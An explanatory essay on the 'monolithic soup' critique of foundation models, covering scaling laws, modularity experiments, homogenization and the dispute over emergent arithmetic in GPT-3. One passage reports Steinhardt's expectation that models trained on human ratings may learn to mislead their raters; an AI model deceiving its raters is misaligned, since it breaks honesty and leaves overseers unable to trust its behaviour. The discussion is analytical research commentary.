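# The "monolithic soup" critique of foundation models: unpredictability, opacity and whether modular design helps

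## Background: shared weights, scaling laws and modules

A foundation model is a neural network that developers train once on broad data, such as a large slice of the public web, and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. The same network answers questions, translates and writes code, without a separate component for each task. Some critics object that one very large set of shared weights, which developers improve mainly by making it larger, gains abilities that nobody predicted and has no parts that people can inspect or change separately. "Monolithic soup" is an informal label for this complaint, which people usually trace to two 2021 papers, one by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues and the other by Emily Bender and colleagues. Critics tend to propose modular design as the remedy.

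### Tokens, weights and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common method splits this sentence into seven tokens: "Lei" and "den" for the rare name, one for each of the four ordinary words, and one for the full stop. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, also known as parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training.

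Nobody knows how to choose good weights by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers instead start with random values and have the model guess the next word in a snippet of text. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

The nudging uses a measure of error called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text, and lower is better.

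Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on its customer-service transcripts, for instance. The procedure is the same nudging as before, and in its plain form it moves the same weights that already serve everything else the model does. (Cheaper variants train only a small number of weights.)

### One set of weights for every task

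In the early 2000s, engineers who wanted to let people search French documents in English might have written separate programs to parse the query, translate it into French and rank the documents. If the translation was right but the documents were badly ordered, the fault would be in the ranking program, and they could rewrite it without changing the translation program.

A dense model uses all its weights for every piece of text it processes, and has nothing that corresponds to those files. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that multiply it by large grids of weights. The grids are the same whether the token belongs to a French sentence, a sum or a Python function. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and by 2022 the largest dense language models had more than 500 billion.

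Researchers with access to a model can read every one of those numbers and record how each internal component responds to a prompt. As Quanta Magazine points out, these data don't provide an explanation and are little help in predicting what the model will do with a new prompt. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) acknowledges that large end-to-end models perform very well but calls their computations "highly entangled and opaque."

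The older approach had problems too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe rule-based language systems as transparent by design but brittle, because people had to list the unusual cases in real language by hand, which proved unworkable for all but the smallest domains. The programs in a pipeline also weren't fully independent in practice, because a bad parse produces a bad translation, which gives the ranker the wrong words.

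Shared weights are also not necessarily inseparable. A dense model uses every weight on every token, but many of those multiplications may contribute almost nothing to a particular answer. The model could still contain distinct parts, even if nobody has labelled them.

### What a scaling law predicts

Engineers can't say in advance which weights a training run will end with. They can often say quite well what loss it will reach. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a regular curve as model size, data and computation grow, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. A scaling law is a fitted formula for such a curve. The simplest version covers model size alone:

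L(N) = E + A/N^a

Here L is the loss and N is the number of weights. E is the loss that remains however large the model gets. For a model of a given size, A sets how far L is above E, and the exponent a sets how quickly that gap shrinks as N grows.

With the invented values E = 2, A = 100 and a = 0.25, a model with 100 million weights has N^0.25 = 100 and a loss of 2 + 100/100 = 3. A model sixteen times larger, with 1.6 billion weights, has N^0.25 = 200 and a loss of 2.5. Another sixteenfold increase, to 25.6 billion, brings the loss to 2.25. Every sixteenfold increase halves the distance to the floor of 2, so each step adds far more weights than the last but lowers the loss by less. Because the formula has three unknown constants, those three models would be enough to calculate them and to forecast a loss of 2.125 for an untrained model with about 410 billion weights. Real teams use many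 more models because measurements are noisy.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller version to more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. It adds a term for D, the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because text is partly unpredictable: plenty of words could follow "for lunch we had". The term in N is the cost of having a finite model, and the term in D is the cost of training it on finite data. (In the simpler formula the amount of data stays fixed, so its cost disappears into E.)

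The same team used its results to plan Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, had used the same amount of computing to train 280 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. For these sizes, the formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored over 7% higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model gets right, and the formula has no term for the exam score.

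It is unclear how far to trust such a curve outside the measured range. Kaplan and colleagues advised using a tenfold increase in computation mostly to increase model size, with models 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues, who matched each run's learning-rate schedule to its length, concluded that model size and data should grow about equally. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits six models from the open Pythia family and reports that leaving out the floor E changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The curve appears real, but its constants depend on how it is fitted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) seems right to treat a scaling law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that these fits usually hold the architecture and the training data constant.

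The more important limit for the critique is that L is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. That could be the difference between hopeless and competent arithmetic, but it lowers the average by only 0.0004, too little to notice on the curve.

A model that is better overall can still have higher loss on some kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, a larger model from another developer, on sixteen sections of a public text collection. Chinchilla had lower loss on all but two, a set of mathematics problems and a set of chat logs. Because the two models had different training data, the comparison does not test the scaling law itself.

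*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) offers a way to see how a smooth average could even hide jumps. In that model, prediction consists of a long list of separate units, each with one loss before the network has learned it and a lower loss afterwards. Average loss is the sum of these losses, weighted by how often each unit comes up. If the frequencies follow a power law and larger networks learn more of the list, starting from the most common units, then the average also falls roughly as a power law, although every single unit improved in one step. Whether real networks work like this is a further question. The derivation is enough to show that a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden abilities. (Writers on the subject use "emergence" both for an ability absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and for any behaviour that training induces and nobody explicitly built.)

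### What counts as a module

Software engineers had to decide what counts as a part long before anyone trained a language model. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, discussed modules as a means of making a system more flexible and easier to comprehend, and added that the benefit depends on how one draws the boundaries. For a neural network, that comes down to three tests of any candidate part:

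- Inspection: can someone understand it by looking at it alone?
- Change: can someone alter it and leave the rest working as before?
- Removal: can someone take it out without damage elsewhere?

The translator in the search pipeline does well on all three. Without it, English speakers can still search English documents. Few real systems pass perfectly, though. The usual case is what Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* calls a "nearly decomposable" system, in which the interactions among subsystems are weak but not negligible. A module is therefore a part that can be inspected, changed or removed with little effect on the rest, and the size of that effect should be measured.

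In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested the effect of removing neurons (units inside a layer that each output one number) from three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. For each of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, they set to zero the 2% of neurons that were most active on that kind of text relative to the others. They then measured how much more the loss rose on each kind of text than when they zeroed an equal number of random neurons. This extra loss averaged between 1.82 and 3.37 on the matching kind of text, depending on the model, and was close to zero on the other kinds.

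They then repeated the exercise with academic subjects, and this time the tests gave conflicting results. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which group of subjects a question belonged to, with over 85% accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models was strongly selective for one group, and zeroing the most selective ones did little damage specific to a group. Information that a researcher can read from a network's activity may therefore not be stored in a part that can be removed.

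The code neurons are less separable than they first appeared. When Armstrong and colleagues zeroed them, accuracy on school-level maths problems, which are in plain English, fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than under random removal. A finding of "no damage elsewhere" therefore covers only the abilities that were tested. Researchers have also seen other components take over the work of a part they had switched off, which Quanta Magazine describes as self-repair, so a missing symptom is weak evidence that the part did nothing.

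In designed modularity, the architecture or the training procedure imposes the division, as when engineers divided up the search pipeline. Learned modularity arises in training without anyone imposing it, as Armstrong and colleagues found for languages. *Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes groups of neurons that specialise during pre-training from components that developers build afterwards for a chosen purpose.

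Learned modularity may extend beyond languages. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models, each with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most to the answer, then replaced those neurons' activity with activity from an altered version of the problem. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

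This is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that separable neurons form only where the training data was separate at the level of tokens, since problems about people's feelings and problems about falling objects are both written in ordinary English. The studies differ so much (in model size, in how they pick neurons, and in whether they divide by topic or by kind of reasoning) that both sets of measurements could well be correct and the "only" too strong.

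With designed modularity, engineers know where the boundaries are before training starts, though they can't be sure that each function will stay within its module. With learned modularity, they have to find the boundaries after training, in each new model, and the groups they find may not be interpretable. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) detects modules from the weights alone, as sets of neurons with strong connections inside the set and weak ones outside it. A set can meet this definition even if no one can explain what it does.

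One widely used design, the mixture of experts, combines the two kinds. A router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so most of the model's weights are unused for any given token. Developers adopted the design mainly to make models larger without a matching rise in computation, and training usually determines what each expert specialises in.

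## What Bommasani et al. and Bender et al. argue

The phrase "monolithic soup" has no clear origin. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) don't use it in the main text of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, don't use it where they discuss emergence, evaluation, theory or interpretability, the topics closest to the complaint. The label also suggests that the two papers agree more than they do. Bommasani and colleagues worry that many applications depend on a few models whose abilities and inner workings nobody understands. Bender and colleagues worry about energy use, training data that nobody can know in full, and readers who mistake fluent text for the words of someone who means them.

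### Two senses of emergence

More than a hundred Stanford researchers wrote the Bommasani report, which introduced the term "foundation model". They define emergence as behaviour that training induces and nobody explicitly builds, and they trace it to long before language models. With the machine learning of the 1990s, programmers no longer had to specify how to do a task, because an algorithm could learn that from examples. For harder tasks, such as recognising objects, experts still wrote code to turn raw pixels into more useful features. From about 2010, deep networks learned those features too. Foundation models also develop whole functions that nobody set as a training goal.

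Bommasani and colleagues' main example is in-context learning. A user describes a task in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model does it without any change to its weights. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT-2, and they say that nobody had specifically trained it for in-context learning or expected the ability to arise. That may be slightly overstated, since Steinhardt's 2021 reply, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, credits a 2018 paper with the first hint of it.

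Steinhardt also thought their definition was better suited to self-organising systems. He uses "emergence" to mean a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity, as when rising temperature melts ice.

A behavior can be emergent in one of these senses but not another. Suppose an image network gradually learns to detect edges, as engineers expect. Bommasani and colleagues would call this emergent because nobody wrote the edge detector. Steinhardt might not, because the network never changes abruptly or in kind. Melting ice does meet his definition, even though it can be predicted from the temperature.

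So neither definition implies surprise. A critic who says that abilities appear without warning also has to show that they could not have been forecast from measurements on smaller models. Jason Wei and colleagues later included this condition in their definition of "emergent ability". Steinhardt finds it striking that arithmetic emerges in GPT-3 over only a thirtyfold increase in model size, but that doesn't settle whether anyone could have forecast it.

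He still concludes that, if new behaviours appear routinely and sometimes quickly, a skill such as hacking could enable misuse before anyone has time to respond. He also expects deceptive behaviour as models get better at planning and as developers train them on human ratings, which a model can raise by misleading its raters.

### Homogenization and shared failures

Homogenization is the reliance of many applications on the same few methods or models. Bommasani and colleagues describe it increasing in stages, as machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share a network design, and foundation models let them share a trained network. By 2021, almost all leading language-processing systems were adaptations of a few models, such as BERT and T5. Every system built on one of these models can inherit its defects as well as its improvements.

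Developers can work around known flaws in a shared component, but the Stanford team worries that nobody has a list of a foundation model's flaws, because nobody specified its behaviour. Many applications could then fail together in a way that none of their developers had thought to check. Steinhardt adds that homogenization slows repair, because developers can't easily replace the enormous datasets behind the models. By his estimate, a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology.

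It isn't obvious that adapted models really do fail together, since adaptation changes a model as well. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. They had in mind cases like a job applicant whom every company rejects because all of them use similar screening software. Their measure is a ratio:

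H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

Suppose two systems each misclassify two out of four people. If their errors were independent, both would fail about 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of people. If both fail Alice and Bob, the observed share is 50% and H is 2. If one fails Alice and Bob while the other fails Angelique and Bernardo, no one is misclassified by both and H is 0. An H of 1 means the overlap is what we would expect from the failure rates alone.

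The team first tested the effect of sharing training data. In one condition every system learned from the same sample of records, and in the other each had its own sample of equal size from the same source. The records came from 1,000 German credit contracts, 21,790 American law students and 3.6 million people in US census data. The systems predicted outcomes such as whether a person has a job or health insurance. Sharing the sample generally raised H, with some exceptions, but barely changed error rates, so a check of accuracy alone would have shown little difference between the two conditions.

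The experiments on shared models gave a less tidy result. For images, the systems had to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings and whether they were wearing a necklace. (The team had also tried eyeglasses and neckties, but dropped them because no system made enough errors for anyone to fail all four tasks.) It built the systems in three ways:

- training from scratch on the celebrity photographs;
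- fine-tuning CLIP, a foundation model that OpenAI trained on images and text;
- "probing", which leaves CLIP's weights alone and trains a simple classifier on its internal activity.

For text, the team adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification datasets, including film reviews and hate speech. They used fine-tuning, probing and BitFit, which adjusts only a small group of weights called biases. They ran each method with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices.

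The results only partly fit the hypothesis that shared weights cause shared failures. Under that hypothesis, H should be highest for probing, which keeps 100% of the foundation model's weights, followed by BitFit, which keeps 99.92%, then fine-tuning, which keeps none unchanged, and finally systems trained from scratch, which share no foundation model. For images, systems trained from scratch had the highest H, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. For text, probing was highest, as predicted, but BitFit and fine-tuning were about equal, even though BitFit keeps far more weights unchanged.

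Bommasani et al. suspect that the systems trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid. If so, the image experiment is weak evidence about the effect of sharing a model, because the CLIP systems also had the benefit of far more training data. The text experiment can't separate the two effects either, since it had no systems trained from scratch. A cleaner test would compare systems that all use one foundation model with systems that each use a different one of similar quality. There is fair evidence that shared data produces shared failures. Whether shared models do too seems to depend on how developers adapt them.

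### What tests and average loss can miss

Homogenization would be less of a worry if developers could establish what a model can do before anyone builds on it. In the Stanford report, Bommasani and colleagues doubt that current methods allow this. Whoever designs a test has to decide in advance what it's for, which is difficult when nobody anticipated the ability. They point out that ordinary task-based tests offered no clear way to discover in-context learning, so researchers had to interact with GPT-3 directly to find it. The report predicts many more discoveries of this kind and calls for more systematic methods of exploration.

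Loss is easy to measure, but it is useful only as a proxy for things people care about, such as the quality of the text a model writes. The authors accept that this proxy has worked well in some settings, but they think it will probably fail for more diverse abilities and for considerations other than accuracy.

Their chapter on theory makes the gap more precise. It divides the life of a foundation model into pretraining on broad data and adaptation to a task, then bounds the loss on that task:

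task loss ≤ L* + generalization error

L* is the lowest loss on the task that any permitted adaptation of the model could reach. The generalization error is the extra loss from adapting with a limited number of examples, and researchers already study it in ordinary machine learning. The connection between pretraining loss and L* is unsolved. Two models could both have a pretraining loss of 2.0, but one might adapt well to medical questions while the other doesn't. Bommasani et al. want to know when a low pretraining loss guarantees a low L*, and they expect the answer to depend on the data, the architecture and the training objective.

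In-context learning doesn't fit this framework, because the model does a new task without any adaptation step that changes its weights. The authors say that explaining it might require opening up the network itself. (They call their approach "modularized", but the modules are stages of a mathematical analysis. It makes no claim that the network has separable parts.)

### One model or many

Bommasani and colleagues describe a spectrum of what researchers might find inside a foundation model. At one end, the model uses a limited set of general mechanisms for everything, such as one for comparing quantities and another for assigning meanings to words. At the other, it is more like a large collection of independent expert models stored in one file. They call this the "one model–many models" question and say that nobody knows where foundation models lie on the spectrum.

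Bommasani et al. think it unlikely that the weights GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French. This is surprising in a founding text of the soup critique, since it suggests that some abilities may already be fairly separate.

Their example of addition shows most clearly how one would investigate this. Suppose researchers identify the mechanism by which a model adds two numbers. They can then check whether the model uses the same mechanism to solve a word problem about apples or train tickets. If it does, they have learned something about both tasks and can be more confident that the model has a general notion of addition. If it doesn't, they have some reason to doubt that what they found was addition at all.

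Separate mechanisms for each task would help an engineer who wants to change how a model translates without touching its arithmetic. But they would have a drawback that critics of the "soup" tend to overlook. Understanding how a model does one task would help little with the next, so researchers would have to study every adaptation afresh. Shared mechanisms could make a model easier to understand, provided there aren't too many of them.

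Models at both ends of the spectrum have parts, however. A critic who calls a model soup usually means that its computations divide neither by task nor into mechanisms a person could recognise, which places it outside the spectrum. Bommasani and colleagues ask whether foundation models' lack of interpretability is intrinsic, and treat this as a question for research. They don't claim that the models are soup in this sense.

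They warn that a method that explains one output may mislead people who generalise from it, and that a model's own account of its reasoning could be fluent without being true. Small changes in wording also make a model's behaviour harder to explain. GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews differed between prompts ending "Her sentiment towards the film was" and "My overall feeling was that the movie was", and they couldn't say whether the two prompts draw on the same mechanism.

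### Training data that nobody can know

Bender and colleagues published a few months before the Stanford team and asked whether language models can be too big. Their table of recent models runs from BERT, with 340 million weights and 16 GB of training text, to Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion weights and 745 GB. The two largest models in the table, GShard and Switch-C, are mixtures of experts rather than dense models. Bender and colleagues never mention this in the body of the paper, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

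Bender et al. call the training data "unfathomable". At roughly 3,000 characters a page, the 570 GB they list for GPT-3 would fill about 190 million pages. They argue that, despite the volume of text, each step of collection narrows the range of people it represents. GPT-2's developers gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Another widely used dataset leaves out any page that contains one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This may remove pornography and some hate speech, but it also removes pages from online communities where LGBTQ people use some of those words about themselves.

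Testing the finished model can't fully make up for not knowing what is in its training data. An auditor looking for bias has to know in advance which social groups might matter, and most of the work that Bender and colleagues reviewed started from categories that US law protects. Bommasani and colleagues raise a similar problem with evaluation, which is that nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't thought of. The measuring tools can also be faulty. One popular toxicity detector gave higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned certain marginalised groups.

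Bender and colleagues say developers incur "documentation debt" when they collect a dataset without documenting it and it becomes too large to document afterwards. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers.

Modular design would do little to solve these problems with training data, because a network with perfectly separable parts would still have learned from 190 million pages that nobody had read. A dense model trained on a small, well-documented collection would meet most of the paper's requirements for data, even if its weights were impossible to interpret.

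One objection is that the remedy would give up much of what large models are good for. Bender and colleagues consider a version of this. Larger language models have helped improve speech recognition, and deaf people benefit through better automatic captions. They reply that a larger model isn't the only way to improve captions. If large models turn out to be essential for such uses, they would look for ways to limit the harm, such as watermarking generated text so that people can detect it. That seems a reasonable answer for captions, but a less convincing one for every use of a general model, where nobody has shown that a small documented dataset would do as well.

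### Fluent text and missing meaning

Bender and colleagues also dispute what high test scores show. A language pairs forms (sounds or written words) with meanings, and a language model's training data contains only forms. They conclude that such a model doesn't understand language, even if it passes tests designed to measure understanding. They cite studies in which researchers removed accidental cues from test questions and found that the models had been relying on them.

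Bender et al. argue that a language model's text seems to make sense because the reader supplies the coherence. People automatically interpret language by modelling the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it, even when no person did. They call a system a "stochastic parrot" if it stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning.

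The practical danger is misplaced trust. Bender et al. describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software rendered his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. Because the translation was fluent, a reader who couldn't check the original had no sign that it was wrong.

The claim about meaning is difficult to test by looking at performance, because Bender and colleagues can attribute any success to clever manipulation of form. Their argument therefore gives no basis for predicting which tasks a larger model will fail. The premise about data also applies to fewer models than it once did, since developers now train many on images as well as text. The point about readers doesn't depend on either issue, because a fluent answer is weak evidence about the process that produced it, whether or not the model understands anything.

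In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, another reply to the Stanford report, Malik calls these models "castles in the air" because they have no grounding in perception and action. He objects to treating language models as a template for all AI research, and urges universities to pursue a wider range of ideas. He doesn't oppose the general method of pretraining followed by fine-tuning, which his own group helped to pioneer in computer vision. A modular model trained only on text would also lack grounding in perception and action.

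Marcus and Davis, in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, are more concerned with reliability. Programmers can build a web browser because the operating system underneath it stores and retrieves files almost perfectly. They say foundation models fail erratically. BERT completed "A robin is a" with "bird", and gave the same answer for "A robin is not a". Given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead."

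They list seven things they think a real foundation for AI needs, including an explicit record of the state of the world, reusable knowledge, common sense and the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts. They also come closest to arguing for modular systems. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, combined many specialised techniques, and AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus had architectures designed for particular kinds of game.

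These examples show that specialised designs can be very strong in a narrow domain, but not that they are easier to understand. AlphaGo itself relies on neural networks. Marcus and Davis also complained that foundation models are bad at arithmetic and have no natural way to use a database. That criticism no longer holds up well, because developers now routinely connect models to calculators, search engines and databases. But this fix partly supports their argument, since it hands some of the work to separate programs.

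### Five claims to test

The soup critique combines points from these papers and the replies to them with points that neither founding paper makes. It consists of five claims, and the evidence could support some of them but not others.

1. Abilities appear without warning. Bommasani and colleagues support this with in-context learning, although their definition of emergence doesn't require a sudden change, and Steinhardt supplies the idea of a threshold. Bender and colleagues don't make the claim. They mostly describe steady gains from larger models and more data, and doubt that the gains amount to understanding. The way to test it is to forecast a large model's abilities from smaller ones and see whether the forecast fails.

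2. A change in one place spreads. Bommasani and colleagues say that defects pass from a foundation model to the systems built on it. They also discuss catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new rapidly loses what it had learned before, and they note that even targeted edits cause significant forgetting if engineers repeat them. Bender and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a way to fit a model to particular tasks, and perhaps to keep it up to date with social change, but raise no concern about side effects elsewhere in the network. A test would change one behaviour and measure many unrelated ones.

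3. The inside has no legible parts. Neither paper claims this. Bommasani and colleagues leave the matter open and suspect that at least arithmetic and translation are largely separate. Bender and colleagues want more research into how models achieve their results, but offer no view of what it would find. The claim would be wrong if researchers could identify parts, say what they do, and alter them with little effect on the rest.

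4. Smooth totals conceal what happens underneath. Both papers give this some support. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that average loss will remain a good guide to diverse abilities. Bender and colleagues make a similar point about benchmark scores, which can rise because a model exploits accidental cues, and they recommend looking at worst cases as well as averages. To test the claim, one would compare models with nearly equal loss and see how far they differ on particular tasks.

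5. Modular design would cure these faults. Neither paper argues for this as a general remedy. Bommasani and colleagues do praise models that look up facts in an outside collection of text, because developers can then correct a fact by replacing a passage, with no need to retrain the network. Bender and colleagues recommend documentation, careful planning and consultation with the people a system might harm. Marcus and Davis are the most sympathetic to specialised parts, but they offer examples of success at games and quizzes, which don't bear directly on the other four claims. A proper test would compare modular and dense systems of similar ability and check whether the modular ones are in fact easier to predict, inspect and change.

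## Arithmetic in GPT-3 and the dispute over sudden abilities

Addition is a convenient test of the claim that abilities appear without warning, because every answer is right or wrong and the problems get harder one digit at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, the largest version got every two-digit addition right when the prompt included a few worked examples. The six smallest versions, with up to 6.7 billion weights, all got fewer than a fifth right. The largest version's scores also fell steeply as the numbers got longer, according to figures in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022):

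| Numbers to add | No examples in the prompt | A few examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit | 76.9% | 100% |
| Three-digit | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit | 0.65% | 9.3% |

Someone who saw a smaller model score close to zero might have concluded that it couldn't add at all. The dispute is over whether they would have been right, or whether the scoring hid an ability that was already growing.

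### Abilities that smaller models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected results of this kind from earlier experiments. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above that level. Chance is 25% on a test with four options per question, and practically zero on a four-digit sum.

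They measured scale by the number of weights and by the number of arithmetic operations in training. Their list includes these abilities, with the scale at which each one appeared (LaMDA and PaLM are Google models):

| Ability | Model | Weights | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
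| Answering MMLU exam questions (57 topics) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering MMLU exam questions (30 topics) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling apart the senses of a word (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Gaining from written-out steps on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

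The scale at which an ability appears varies between families of models. BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, includes one that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 first scored above chance on it at 13 billion weights, and LaMDA at about 68 billion. A LaMDA model with 29 billion weights still scored near zero, although it took as much computation to train as the 13-billion-weight GPT-3. PaLM, with 62 billion weights, beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design could explain PaLM's advantage.

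The model sizes are also far apart. GPT-3 has no version between 13 and 175 billion weights, and Gopher has none between 7.1 and 280 billion. A score that climbed steadily across one of those gaps would look like a jump.

Sudden improvement wasn't the rule, either. Two members of the team sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and listed 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly with model size. On many of the others, no model beat chance. The mixed arithmetic test is among the 67 emergent tasks, but five versions of a simpler arithmetic test improved smoothly.

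### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues instead that models may improve smoothly at each token of an answer, while the researcher's choice of score makes the improvement look abrupt. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

A model gives the right token a probability p = e^(−loss), so if loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and that it earns credit only if all of them are right, a rule known as exact match. If errors are independent, the chance of success is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of five tokens:

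| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Exact match gives credit only when every token is correct, so a model that gets half of its tokens right looks almost incapable. Gradual improvement from there can look like a new ability.

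A family of models with a regular scaling law shows the same effect. Suppose the loss on answer tokens halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 2 to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The chance of getting a token right then rises from 14% to 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%, while exact-match accuracy on five-token answers rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, 8%, 29% and 54%. On a graph with a logarithmic size axis, exact-match accuracy looks flat for the two smallest models and then climbs steeply, even though the loss halved at every step.

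Small test sets make the flat part of the performance curve look flatter. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model whose true accuracy is 0.7% has about an even chance of answering every question wrong, and its developers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way, because the usual score depends only on which option the model assigns the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the right one's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from no credit to full credit, while the squared error in that probability falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. The score on a whole test will jump only if the right option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size.

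Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. When a model adds numbers, a mistake in carrying can also make the next digit wrong. If errors always came together, a model would get every token right or every token wrong, so exact-match accuracy would equal the per-token accuracy, p, and exact-match scoring would not create a jump. A token also isn't always a single digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives "147" as an example of a single token in some models' vocabularies.

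GPT-3's scores suggest that long sums are hard only partly because they have more digits to get right. If each digit had the same chance p of being right in every sum, 80.4% accuracy with three digits would imply a p of about 93%, and therefore about 70% accuracy with five. The actual figure was 9.3%, so GPT-3 must also have become less accurate on individual digits as the numbers grew longer. This doesn't refute the explanation, which compares models of different sizes on the same task, but it means that p can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

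### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 and its close relative InstructGPT. OpenAI offered public access to four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. The team gave each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest size. When the team rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the models improved smoothly with size.

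They also generated more test questions so they could measure very low accuracies. Every model scored above chance, even under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the smaller models had some ability that earlier tests were too small to detect. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion weights and couldn't have seen a bend there.

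For their second test, they surveyed BIG-bench to see where the jumps occur. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 would give 40/10 = 4, while scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 would give 39/1 = 39. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for over 92% of the abilities.

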